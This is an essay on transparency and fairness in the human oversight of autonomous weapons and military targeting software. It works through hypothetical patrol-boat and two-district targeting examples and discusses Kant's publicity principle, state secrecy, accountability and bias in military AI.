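# Transparency and Fairness in Human Supervision of Autonomous Military Systems

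## What transparency and fair human oversight mean for autonomous military systems

Autonomous military systems are machines that carry out military tasks with little or no human direction while they operate. The most disputed are autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without a human doing so. People still oversee, or supervise, these weapons by setting limits on them, watching them, approving or stopping their actions, and answering for the results. States and publics often demand that this oversight be open to scrutiny and that the people who do it act fairly. Both demands become harder to meet when the systems of two or more states, whether rivals or allies, operate in the same space.

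### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

Autonomous weapons do not have to use artificial intelligence, and some are old and crude. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, counts mines as autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It also includes certain loitering munitions, which circle an area until a target appears, and the rapid-fire guns that ships use against incoming missiles.

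Autonomous weapons all work in roughly the same way. A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure heat, shape, speed or sound, for example, and the weapon uses force when the readings match a "target profile", a generalized description of a type of object, such as the radar signature of a class of military vehicle. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes the same feature as a period after activation in which the weapon can apply force in response to sensor input, without an immediate human command. Governments agreed on a longer wording in September 2026, but Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) argues that it leaves key questions open.

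Militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene in real time. The ICRC fears that militaries are moving away from these practices.

Decision support software sorts intelligence, forecasts enemy movements or nominates targets, and a person then decides what to do. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish this software from autonomous weapons by how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas a person has to believe the same error from decision support software and act on it. However, the software can be used in more stages of targeting, because staff can use it to draw up target lists, choose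 munitions and assess damage afterwards, while an autonomous weapon operates only during the mission.

Whether a system meets the definition of an autonomous weapon can depend on its settings. The US Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so independently. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that an operator who passively approves every recommendation effectively turns a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes such passive approval more likely.

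### Two patrol boats

In a hypothetical case, states A and B claim the same stretch of sea, and each patrols it with armed, uncrewed boats. Before a patrol, one of A's commanders sets the area, the hours and a target profile, and allows the boat to fire on any vessel that matches the profile and approaches at speed. A supervisor ashore watches five such boats on one screen and has eight seconds to veto a shot. One of B's boats turns sharply towards one of A's, which receives no veto and fires. The burst disables B's boat, and some of the rounds hit a fishing boat behind it and wound two of the crew.

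On its face, this is one of the easier uses of autonomy to defend, because warships are military objectives by nature and the ICRC considers such targets less risky than, say, trucks that soldiers have borrowed from civilians. But the same paper lists escalation and unforeseen interactions with an enemy's weapon systems among the dangers. B's boat may have turned because its software was reacting to A's boat, in which case nobody on either side chose the encounter that followed.

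### What a supervisor can do, and when

A's people had most of their control before the boats met. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the trust that people can place in its performance. Designers, testers and trainers supply much of the indirect control. Commanders add to it by restricting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, so in its view the commander must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. A's commander would have had to consider fishing boats beyond the target. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins.

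During an engagement, a supervisor can watch the weapon, approve or refuse an attack, or shut the weapon down. How useful these options are depends on the time available, the communications link, and what the screen shows.

Afterwards, people can preserve the logs, assess the damage, report and investigate the incident, and change the settings or withdraw the boat. The system's traceability and explainability matter here. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct the data, settings and decisions that led to an outcome. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a system produced a given output. A's navy might have a log of every sensor reading and still be unable to say why the software classed B's turn as an attack.

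A human supervisor is commonly described as "in the loop" if the weapon needs approval for each engagement, "on the loop" if the supervisor can watch and intervene, and "out of the loop" if the supervisor can do neither. A's supervisor was on the loop. That label omits most of what matters, including the role of the commander who chose the area and the profile. It also covers the weapon as a whole, although Firlej and Taeihagh point out that triggering, targeting, navigation and mobility can each have a different level of autonomy. For example, a precision-guided munition may move and trigger by itself while a human chooses the target. The Samsung sentry gun they describe detects targets by itself but does not trigger by itself.

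The larger problem is that a person can be in the loop without exercising judgement. The US delegation told UN experts that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgement, if any. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, hold that this pilot has meaningful control. Their criteria are an informed, conscious decision, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and a tested weapon with a trained operator. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, considers even "meaningful human control" too weak a phrase, since a kill switch that nobody ever touches can satisfy it. UN negotiators now use "human judgement and control" to mean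 the human role that lawful use requires, but they do not all interpret the phrase the same way. In a UN transcript from September 2026, Turkey insists that it does not require constant direct control at every phase.

### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most for autonomous weapons:

- **Distinction:** parties must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
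- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** those who plan or decide on an attack must take the steps open to them to check the target and to spare civilians.

Lawyers for A and B might well disagree about whether an armed conflict existed when the boat fired, and so about whether these rules applied.

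States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 states parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. In November 2026 they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but they gave their expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument whose legal status they will settle later, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

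### Transparency for whom

Transparency means making information about a system, its use or its supervision available to a stated audience. The definition specifies an audience because people who call for transparency often leave it out. After the shot in the disputed waters, there would be at least five audiences, each with different questions.

| Audience | What they would want to know | What State A could reasonably withhold |
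|---|---|---|
| The supervisor | What the sensors had detected, how reliable the match was, how many seconds remained, whether a stop command would arrive in time | Intelligence about B with no bearing on the decision |
| The chain of command and the legislature | Whether the boat kept within its limits, what the supervisor saw and did, what earlier tests had found, who assigned five boats to one person | From commanders, very little; from open sessions of the legislature, technical details that a closed committee can examine |
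| The public | Whether a person could have stopped the shot, which rules applied, who was hurt, what the navy has changed since | The target profile, the sensors' weak points, the supervisor's name |
| Other states | Whether A meant to fire, whether its other boats would do the same, whom to call | The target profile, the length of the veto period, the software |
| The people harmed | Why the rounds hit them, whether anyone knew they were there, who will answer for it and pay | Design details that would not alter the explanation |

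The target profile shows why one disclosure rule cannot work for everyone. A's supervisor and commander need to know the profile and how the boat responds to spoofing (false signals meant to deceive its sensors). The ICRC says that using a weapon without this kind of understanding amounts to blind firing. But B's navy could use the same facts to fool or provoke the boat. Anything A publishes for its own citizens also reaches B, so the public will get less information than a parliamentary committee does.

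This does not give A a general licence for secrecy. The reason for hiding the profile from B does not justify hiding it from A's own investigators, and it has no bearing on whether A should tell the fishing crew that one supervisor was watching five boats. Sometimes the rival state has the stronger claim to information. If the shot was a malfunction, B's commanders need to hear so over a hotline within minutes, well before A's public does. Hotlines are a typical confidence-building measure, an agreed step that lowers the risk of states misreading each other.

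Diplomats have so far paid most attention to transparency within the military. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the CCW's experts that a later report has replaced, called for understandable interfaces, a responsible chain of command, and internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents. It encouraged states to voluntarily exchange practices on legal review, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It did not require states to publish the findings of investigations or share them with the people who were hurt.

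### Fair in what sense

Fairness also means several things here, and a navy could satisfy one of them while failing another.

Fair oversight may mean equal protection from error, so that no one faces more wrongful risk than others without good reason. A frequent cause of unfairness in this sense is unintended bias, a systematic error in data or design that makes a system treat some groups or places worse. Suppose A's engineers trained the boat's software mostly on pictures of steel-hulled fishing boats, and it mistakes one in 1,000 steel boats for a patrol craft but one in 100 wooden boats. If 95 per cent of the local fleet is steel, the overall error rate is about 1.5 in 1,000, which might look acceptable in a test report. But crews on wooden boats face ten times the risk of crews on steel ones, and if they mostly come from B, the added risk falls mostly on people from B. Testers have to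 break the results down by group to detect this difference.

It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control. A's supervisor, with eight seconds and five boats, is the obvious person to blame but perhaps the wrong one. Blanchard and Bruun describe a "many hands problem", in which a weapon's behaviour reflects decisions by many people, from design through to use. Horowitz and Scharre describe the opposite failure, an "accountability gap", in which the machine does so much of the work that no human is accountable for a wrongful strike. The GGE on LAWS draft rules out blaming the machine, but that leaves open how to divide responsibility among the humans. Holland Michel proposes that investigators ask whether the user was attentive and whether they trusted the AI uncritically. Those are good questions if investigators also ask whether anybody could have stayed attentive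 under the arrangements that A's commanders made.

Finally, fairness between states requires that the same rules bind all of them. A cannot fairly demand the logs of B's boat while refusing to release its own. Equal rules may still burden some states more than others. For example, a small navy with only one kind of boat gives away far more by describing it. Fairness between states can also conflict with protecting people. A thirty-second veto period would be better for the fishing crews, but if only A adopts it, A's boats will be at a disadvantage against B's.

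### What each kind of evidence can show

Moral argument can show whether a demand for openness or fairness follows from principles people already accept, and whether those who make the demand apply it consistently, but not whether a person can assess a target in eight seconds. Researchers can study that in laboratory experiments by varying the time limit or the display and comparing the results. However, their subjects are often volunteers looking at simulated targets, with no one's life at stake.

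Diplomatic texts are good evidence of what governments will endorse. They are weaker evidence of agreement, since delegations can accept the same phrase but interpret it differently, and weaker still of what armed forces do. Firlej and Taeihagh, who worked from public documents, note that rules of engagement are classified and may better indicate what operators actually have to do. Surveys record answers to questions worded in a particular way. They can show that a public expects human control, but not whether that expectation is wise or would last through a week of fighting at sea.

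The conclusions of models and technical proposals depend entirely on their assumptions. An engineer may be able to prove that nobody could alter a boat's log without detection, but this would not show that the log recorded what the supervisor was thinking, or that any navy would agree to install it. War games put officers or officials in situations like the patrol-boat encounter and can reveal sequences of events that nobody had planned for, but a handful of games is too few to estimate how often such things would happen. Only the records of real incidents and wars show what people and machines did under fire. The governments that hold those records decide which to release, and an encounter in which a supervisor vetoed the shot may leave no public trace.

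## Moral arguments for openness about military force, and for secrecy

A government that withholds the record of a shooting at sea usually says that disclosure would help its enemies. Critics answer that nobody should use force under a rule they are unwilling to state. The best-known version of this argument is a test Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795, which requires less openness than people who cite it often assume.

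### Kant's publicity principle

Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace*, which Jonathan Bennett put into modern English in 2010, is an essay on how states could end war for good. Its second appendix contains the publicity principle: an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is incompatible with publicity. A maxim is the rule a person acts on, together with the purpose the rule serves. The test has four steps:

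1. State the maxim behind the action.
2. Imagine that it became public.
3. Ask whether the plan could still succeed, or whether the announcement would turn everyone against it and defeat its purpose.
4. If the announcement would defeat it, the maxim is unjust. If not, the test gives no verdict.

The argument depends mainly on its third step, which concerns resistance that anyone could foresee by reasoning alone, without knowing who the parties are. Most plans meet some resistance, whether or not they are just. But the resistance Kant describes would come from everybody, so a rival's ambition could not explain it. He concludes that its only possible cause is the injustice with which the maxim threatens everyone.

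In one of Kant's examples, a state watches a neighbour grow powerful and resolves to attack before the neighbour has done it any harm. Announcing this maxim would defeat its purpose, because the neighbour would strike sooner, so Kant rejects it.

Passing Kant's publicity test proves very little because, as Kant himself points out, a ruler with a decisive advantage in power has no need to hide his plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) concludes that the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims may pass.

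### One firing rule, secret and then announced

Suppose State A programs its patrol boats to fire on any vessel that comes within 500 metres at more than 30 knots, unless the supervisor vetoes the shot within eight seconds. A classifies the rule. Whether the rule passes Kant's test depends on what A wants it to achieve.

If A wants to keep attackers away from its boats, an announcement would help, because fishing crews would slow down and B's commanders would know what distance to keep. This maxim passes, but the secrecy looks bad, since it gains A little and leaves a crew racing home ahead of a storm unaware that their speed could get them killed. If A instead wants to sink B's boats one at a time and call each case self-defence, the maxim fails. An announcement would defeat that plan, because B would keep its distance and other governments would see through the pretext. The software is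 identical in both cases, so an investigator would need the orders and discussions of the people who chose the numbers to tell them apart.

Now suppose that A publishes the rule. Kant's second formula is that maxims which need publicity to succeed agree with both right and politics. A warning to shipping looks like a natural example, though Novak (2025) notes in *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations* that Kant never explained the formula. But publishing the rule does not show that it is just. If A's navy were too strong for anyone to resist, A could also announce that its boats would fire on every fishing vessel from B, and lose nothing by it. A would still be attacking civilians, even though it had warned them. Kant's test is therefore weakest where one side has far more machines than the other, or far better ones.

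### How exact a rule, and whose opposition

Once B's officers know A's figures, they can run boats at 29 knots, or hold them 510 metres off, and harass the patrol at little risk. Publishing the exact rule therefore defeats it, but A can still publish a general rule that its boats fire on vessels making fast, close approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on a 1996 essay by the philosopher David Luban, illustrates the problem with a police raid on the mafia. The police hide the date, but nobody thinks this makes the raid unjust. Kant never says how general a maxim should be, so officials can make almost any conduct pass his test by describing it as taking the steps necessary to protect their vessels.

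It is also unclear why a plan that fails when exposed must be unjust. Suppose A's boats are a bluff: their software never permits them to fire, and they deter B only because B does not know this. The bluff would fail if it were made public, yet it endangers nobody, including B's sailors. Kant could reply that a maxim is unjust only if publicity would make it arouse universal opposition as well as defeat itself, but several of his own examples rely on self-defeat alone. In *Logically Private Laws*, Duncan MacIntosh goes further and defends laws that work only if they stay secret.

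Luban repairs the test by asking why the plan would fail if exposed. Exposure counts against a maxim only if whatever defeats it rests at least partly on morally good grounds. This sorts A's secrets fairly well. Fishing crews have good grounds to object to a rule that endangers them, so A may not hide from them that fast approaches draw fire. Officers who want the figures in order to harass the patrol have no such grounds, so A may hide the figures. But B's officers believe they are defending their own sea. Applying Luban's version therefore requires first deciding who is in the right, which Kant had hoped the test would settle.

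### Publicity is not the same as transparency

Writers on global governance often trace modern demands for transparency back to Kant. Novak thinks the connection is much less clear than they suppose. Kant's test is hypothetical, so a minister could carry it out alone and then keep the policy secret. Kant also imagines an ideal public of rational people who care about the common good, and real voters and newspapers may fall well short of that ideal. Novak cites K. R. Davis, who concludes that Kant permits "extreme degrees of secrecy" in politics.

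Novak's own example is negotiation. Diplomats say they must hide their concessions while they bargain, because publicity would cause an outcry and wreck the deal. Kant treats both effects as signs of injustice. But Novak reconstructs the diplomats' maxim as making concessions for the sake of a wider agreement, which they could state openly. If A and B were negotiating a minimum distance between their boats, they could bargain in private and publish the result with their reasons. Novak concedes that private talks can also hide illegitimate concessions.

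Others read Kant as favoring more openness. Zinkin (2016) argues that his moral philosophy contains a duty not to keep one's maxims secret. Kant also condemned secret treaties and held that people can test their arguments only by communicating them to others.

Luban's practical reason for preferring actual to imagined publicity is that officials are more likely to write policies that could withstand exposure if they expect it. This is a better argument for disclosure by A's navy than anything in the appendix, because an officer who judges his own rule in private has every reason to be lenient. A known drawback of disclosure is that civil servants who expect outsiders to read their files may discuss awkward matters aloud instead of in writing, and A's officers could do the same when they choose a firing threshold.

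### Force in the citizens' name

Democratic arguments for openness require actual disclosure from the start. Dorota Mokrosinska, a political philosopher at Leiden University, sets out the usual view in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) before arguing against it. Dennis Thompson, a theorist of democratic secrecy, observed that a government must make its policies public to secure the consent of the governed. Christopher Kutz adds that citizens without this knowledge cannot tell whether they agree with what their state is doing or hold anyone to account for it. If A's voters believe that a person approves every shot, but the boats fire unless somebody objects, the voters have approved a practice their navy does not follow.

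Mokrosinska replies that citizens give officials the power to decide, within limits and by procedures the citizens have set, rather than authorising each decision. A decision can then bind even those who think it mistaken. She argues that if citizens can authorise a policy without assessing its content, they do not need to know the content either. She accepts such secrecy only if officials stay within the limits and citizens can hold them to account, for example through disclosure after the event.

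The second condition is harder to meet. Rahul Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) asks how voters can judge officials who control the information needed to judge them. Later disclosure helps only if the record survives and someone releases it.

Mokrosinska also considers the objection that a secret rule cannot guide anyone. She answers that many rules guide only officials, so a rule for intelligence officers can serve its purpose even if nobody else has read it. She is stricter about deep secrets, whose existence the public does not suspect, than about shallow ones, where people know that the government is hiding something but not what it is. A government can ask citizens not to pry into a shallow secret, but it can claim no such authority over a deep one because it has never told them that the secret exists. So A could ask its citizens to respect the secrecy of its target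 profile only if they knew that its boats selected targets.

A's firing rule fits this scheme imperfectly. A addresses the rule to engineers and officers, but in practice it is also a speed limit for everyone else at sea, enforced by gunfire. By Mokrosinska's reasoning, people should know about a rule they have to follow to stay alive.

Governments also defend secrecy as necessary, an argument Mokrosinska accepts much less readily. Her essay for the Blog of the APA, *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), discusses Gabriel Schoenfeld's defence of the secrecy around the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Schoenfeld held that the survival of democracy outweighed the loss of accountability. Mokrosinska objects that the threshold for such necessity will not stay fixed, because officials can argue that each new danger justifies lowering it. The British government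 used a power reserved for exceptional cases to veto the release of Cabinet minutes about military action in Iraq. The Information Commissioner remarked that, at this rate, such minutes would by definition always count as exceptional.

She concludes that necessity never gives a state authority to keep a secret. It can at most vindicate the secrecy afterwards, if the political community looks back and finds no reason to regret it, much as people are sometimes glad that somebody did a wrong thing. This is consistent with her earlier article. A's navy may keep secrets under rules that citizens have approved, but it gains no authority to suspend those rules when an admiral declares an emergency.

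### What A owes the people it harms

The two wounded members of the fishing crew may come from B and have no vote in A. If so, a right to know that depends on citizenship would not cover them. A human right to know would, but Mokrosinska argues that such a right has little definite content until a state's laws define it. On that view, A's own legislators would decide how much A has to tell them. Her example is a 2013 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld a Belgrade organisation's claim to intelligence records. The court relied on an earlier order by Serbia's own information commissioner to release them.

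The crew have a stronger claim if it rests on the principle that whoever uses force on people owes them a justification. Kant's principle concerns the rights of other human beings, whatever their nationality. John Stuart Mill, whose views on voting are discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that voters should answer to those without a vote, who in his day included all women. His reasoning extends easily to a foreign crew, who bear far heavier consequences of A's naval policy than most of A's voters do.

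Compensation alone would not meet this claim. The crew would still not know whether A had an accident, took a reckless risk or carried out its policy as intended, and they need to know this before they decide whether to fish there again. They may also have evidence that A lacks, but they can use it to contest A's account only if A gives one. If A says its sensors showed nothing behind the target, for example, the crew can answer that they had been transmitting their position for an hour. A's investigators could gain as much from that exchange as the crew.

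A secretive navy might prefer to say that it can neither confirm nor deny that its boats were there. American lawyers call this a Glomar response, and Poland's government took the same position on secret CIA prisons on its territory. According to the encyclopedia, such replies are defensible where people can openly debate the grounds for refusal and procedures exist to check them. They would make little sense here, because B already knows who fired and A's silence would keep the truth mainly from the crew.

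Even if A's engineers cannot explain what the software did, A still has reasons to give, because people armed the boat, wrote the target profile and assigned five boats to one supervisor. The crew can ask those people to defend their choices. A navy that blamed only a software error would not be defending any of them.

A navy in a large war cannot hear every claim within days, and a full explanation may expose a sensor's weak point. For these reasons, A may delay its answer or let an independent examiner see evidence that the crew cannot, but it must still answer.

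### What secrecy protects

Sissela Bok's *Secrets* (1982) holds that every lie needs a justification but that not every secret does. Bok also argues that people need some control over secrecy to protect what they are, intend, do and own. Richard Lee's *Bok* (2011) reproduces both passages. A navy, too, has plans to protect, but the rest of her argument transfers poorly because it concerns the sanity and freedom of individuals, and because the Kirkus Reviews notice of the book says that she tends to mistrust secrecy in public life.

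One military argument for secrecy is surprise, because an enemy who knows where A's boats will be tonight can ambush them. Another is the safety of sources. If A revealed that an engineer in B's shipyard had described B's boats, the engineer might be killed for it. The Carnegie Council's *Global Ethics Corner* (2010) counts compromised spies and lost strategic advantages among the drawbacks of openness.

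Enemies can also plan around any limit they know about. Suppose B learns that A's boats hold their fire when a fishing vessel is within 200 metres of the target. B's commanders may then keep their boats close to fishing vessels, and a limit that A adopted to protect fishing crews will have put them in more danger. This matters especially for autonomous systems, because a human captain would notice the trick and adapt, while software may respond the same way every time until somebody changes it.

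These reasons for secrecy expire at different times. Surprise stops mattering once the attack is over, a threshold may be sensitive until the next software update, and a human source may need protection for life. A government that took its own reasons seriously would set a separate release date for each kind of information instead of withholding the whole file until its most sensitive page can be released.

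None of this justifies lying to the public. Small Wars Journal (2025) distinguishes a lie, which is meant to deceive, from a secret, which is meant to protect, but acknowledges that military deception complicates the ethics. A keeps a secret if it declines to publish the length of the veto period, but it lies to both its own citizens and B if it announces that a person approves each shot when it counts silence as approval.

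Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, gave the boldest defence of secrecy. He thought that some acts may be right only if they stay secret, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. An admiral might reason this way about letting supervisors quietly break the rules when it seems best. Luban calls this doctrine "conspiratorial utilitarianism". Because officials must hide that they are applying it, citizens could never check whether they had applied it well, and that seems reason enough to reject it.

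Officials are more likely to abuse secrecy in more ordinary ways. Scott Horton, in The Intercept (2015), grants that they use it to protect real military secrets, but says that they also use it to hide innocent mistakes, incompetence and failed policies. A's navy could use the same classification to hide both a secret sensor and a veto link that keeps dropping out. Bok (1985), in *Secrets and Deception*, describes a further harm between states. Their distrust, which is often quite reasonable, leads them to arm and to conceal, and the concealment gives their rivals new reasons for distrust.

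### Kant's ban on spies

Kant would have ruled out spying as a source of secret knowledge. The sixth preliminary article of *Toward Perpetual Peace* forbids acts of war that would make mutual confidence impossible afterwards, such as the use of assassins and poisoners. He puts spying in the same class and warns that such practices would carry over from war into peace. Spying also seems to fail his publicity principle, because it only works if the spy conceals what he is doing.

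This does not hold as a blanket ban. Kant accepted that states may defend themselves. Two years later, in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he even accepted that a weaker state may attack first when a neighbour's growing power menaces it, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier example. No state could use such a right responsibly without finding out what its neighbour was preparing. It would have to start investigating before it had proof of a threat, because investigating is how it would get that proof.

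His claim about trust is doubtful too. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's means of monitoring, and each could rely on the agreements partly because it could watch the other. Similarly, if A's intelligence staff discovered that B's boats in the disputed waters turn sharply to avoid collisions, A might be able to stop treating the manoeuvre as an attack.

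Kant's worry does apply to some methods. Frederick the Great of Prussia recommended threatening a local citizen's wife and children to force him to smuggle a spy into the enemy's camp, which is wrong on almost any view. An agent who secretly altered B's target profile would have gone beyond spying into sabotage, and B would have good reason to doubt anything A later told it about software.

### Public policy and secret settings

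Many people who see merit in both sides accept a compromise in which policy should be public but operations may be secret. For example, citizens would debate whether patrol boats may fire without human approval, but the route of a particular patrol would stay secret. Thompson's version, which *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* reports in a footnote, requires that the secrecy be necessary and that there be publicity about the secrecy itself. The second condition can naturally be read to mean that people should know what kinds of things their government hides and why.

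Publishing policy while keeping operational details secret works fairly well for crewed ships. A navy can publish an order to fire only in self-defence and leave each captain to judge whether an approaching vessel is attacking. With autonomous boats, people make much of that judgement in advance by choosing settings for speed, distance and certainty, which apply to every encounter until someone changes them. A navy will want to keep these settings secret as operational details. But they also determine which vessels the boats will fire on, so they are as much a matter of policy as the published order.

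Some invented numbers show how the risk to civilians can rise while the published policy stays the same. Suppose A's software scores each approaching vessel for its resemblance to an attacker, and A's boats fire on those that score above 90. At that setting they miss six attackers in 100 and fire on one harmless vessel in 2,000. After losing a boat, A lowers the setting to 70. The boats now miss only two attackers in 100, but they fire on one harmless vessel in 200. A has increased the risk to fishing crews tenfold to protect boats that carry no crew, and its published policy is still that its boats fire only on vessels they have identified as hostile.

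Publishing every setting would help B too much, but A could publish what the settings do, including the highest rate of error against harmless vessels that it will accept, who may raise that limit, and whether anyone has raised it since the last report. Inspectors from outside the navy could compare the live settings with the published limits. Knowing the error rate would do little to help B defeat a boat.

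The veto period is a harder case because citizens need to know its length to judge whether human supervision is effective, but B could use that information to time an attack. Even if A published only a minimum, B would know how many seconds it could count on. A would have to accept that risk or show the figure only to a legislative committee, in which case citizens would have to take the committee's word.

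The compromise is hardest to maintain when the software changes often. If engineers update it every week, or if it adjusts itself to conditions at sea, last month's error rate may no longer be accurate. A would have to test the boats again after each significant change and announce any result outside the published limits. A navy that found this too slow and kept its boats at sea without doing it could not claim that citizens had approved the rules those boats were following.

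## Moral arguments about fair oversight

A navy could publish the error rates of its autonomous systems every week and still put some civilians in far more danger than others. Publication lets people see the difference in risk, but showing that it is unfair requires a further argument. Supervisors can also complain of unfairness if they are blamed for a machine's mistakes, as can a state whose enemy has far better machines.

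### Equal care in two districts

Suppose the quarrel between A and B spreads ashore, where B's fighters wear no uniforms. A's army uses software to identify them in two districts, each with 9,900 civilians and 100 fighters. The software flags 90 of the fighters in each district. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilians in the harbour district and 5 per cent in the hills, where the engineers had few records of how people travel and use their phones. A supervisor reviews every flag, keeps all the correct ones and rejects 80 per cent of the wrong ones in each district.

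| | Harbour district | Hill district |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Civilians wrongly flagged | 99 | 495 |
| Flags to review | 189 | 585 |
| Wrong flags left after review | about 20 | 99 |
| A civilian's risk of a wrong flag that survives review | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |

The supervisor took equal care in both districts, yet civilians in the hills still face five times the risk of those in the harbour. Rejecting the same share of wrong flags in both districts lowers the total that get through in each, but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. To bring the risk in the hills down to the harbour's level, the supervisor would have to reject 96 per cent of the wrong flags in the hills.

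It is optimistic even to assume that the supervisor checks both lists with equal care. At a minute per flag, the harbour list takes a little over three hours and the hill list nearly ten. If A allows the same 189 minutes for each list, the supervisor has about 19 seconds per hill flag and will probably catch fewer mistakes, especially given automation bias.

A could assign a second reviewer to the hills. If that person independently rejected 80 per cent of the remaining wrong flags, about 20 would be left, the same as at the harbour. But both reviewers would see the same misleading evidence and might well make the same mistakes. A could instead require stronger evidence before the software flags anyone in the hills, though the software would then find fewer fighters. Fairness cannot simply mean equal numbers, because making the harbour figures as bad as the hill figures would also equalise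 the risk but would help nobody.

It also matters which numbers A compares. Suppose the engineers cut the hill error rate to 1 per cent, but only 10 of the 10,000 people there were fighters. The software would flag 9 fighters and about 100 civilians. Civilians in both districts would then run the same risk of a wrong flag, but only 8 per cent of flags in the hills would be right, against 48 per cent at the harbour. Civilians have most reason to care about the risk per person, while the supervisor needs to know how often flags are right to judge how sceptical to be.

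### How software comes to treat people unequally

The word "bias" also has a neutral sense. In this sense, a self-driving car trained on London streets has a bias towards London, and a weapon that searches only for one type of enemy tank has a bias that its users want. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that governments worry about unfair bias instead, though the outcome documents of their talks did not reflect this.

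Unintended bias can start in society, in development or in use. Social bias enters through the data, and even accurate data can carry it. If an army has watched the hills more closely than the harbour, its records will show more militants caught in the hills, and software that learns from those records will keep sending the army back there. Deleting ethnicity or religion from the data may not help, because software is good at finding other patterns that correlate with them.

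During development, engineers choose proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for things they cannot measure. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers also use them heavily. Another system might learn to classify groups of armed men as fighters and then flag a hunting party.

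Bias can also grow after the system enters service. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* describes "data drift", in which conditions on the ground come to differ from those in the training data. As a war goes on, for example, more people have disabilities and civilians change how they move about. The software may therefore get worse at recognising people the war has already hurt.

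The two-district example covers only false flags. Bruun and Bo also describe systems that fail to detect civilians, such as people in wheelchairs, who were missing from the training images. Human review is much weaker against this kind of error, because a supervisor can reject a wrong flag but cannot easily notice a person who is missing from the screen. If software that estimates civilian numbers from phone signals counts 5 people near a target when there are 20, even a conscientious supervisor will weigh the military advantage against the wrong number.

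Ray Acheson, who directs the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, told a UN side event that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it (Acheson, 2025, *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*). One obvious reason is that a bad proxy endangers people everywhere the army uses the software, not just the people one prejudiced soldier meets. However, engineers can run the same software on thousands of test cases from each group and measure the difference, which nobody can do with a thousand soldiers. This requires access to the system, and Blanchard and Bruun list proprietary software, changing algorithms and the many suppliers of data among the obstacles.

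SIPRI does not think anyone can remove bias entirely. More representative data reduces it, but Bruun and Bo point out that collecting such data may mean more surveillance of local people. A could make its software fairer to families in the hills by recording where they go and whom they call. Those families might reasonably prefer that A stop using the software there.

### Does war owe anyone fairness?

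A soldier might object that these arguments rest on a misunderstanding of war. Commanders are allowed to ambush a sleeping enemy or attack with ten times as many troops. Civilians also face unequal risks in war. People who live beside a naval base are in more danger than people who live inland, and hardly anyone calls that discrimination.

Combatants do not owe each other an even contest, as the objection says, but civilians are not contestants. Anyone who puts civilians at risk needs a reason for doing so, and a reason for putting some at more risk than others. Civilians near the base face extra danger because the base is a military objective. Those in the hills face extra danger because of a gap in A's records, which is a poor reason if A knew about the gap and could have avoided relying on the records. If B's fighters in the hills deliberately copied civilian habits, B would share the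 blame, but A would still owe the civilians precautions.

International humanitarian law already prohibits "adverse distinction", meaning discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or sex. The ban clearly protects people in a warring party's power, such as prisoners, but Bruun and Bo note that lawyers disagree about whether it covers targeting. They see the duty to take constant care to spare civilians as a firmer legal basis for addressing bias, because they read it as covering the whole civilian population in all its diversity. If they are right, an army that ignores known bias may be acting illegally as well as unethically.

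A harder objection is that A should protect as many civilians as possible, whoever they are. Other software might leave 70 wrong flags in each district, which would make the risks equal but put 140 civilians in danger instead of 119. It is hard to see how anyone could justify choosing that software to the 21 additional people it would endanger.

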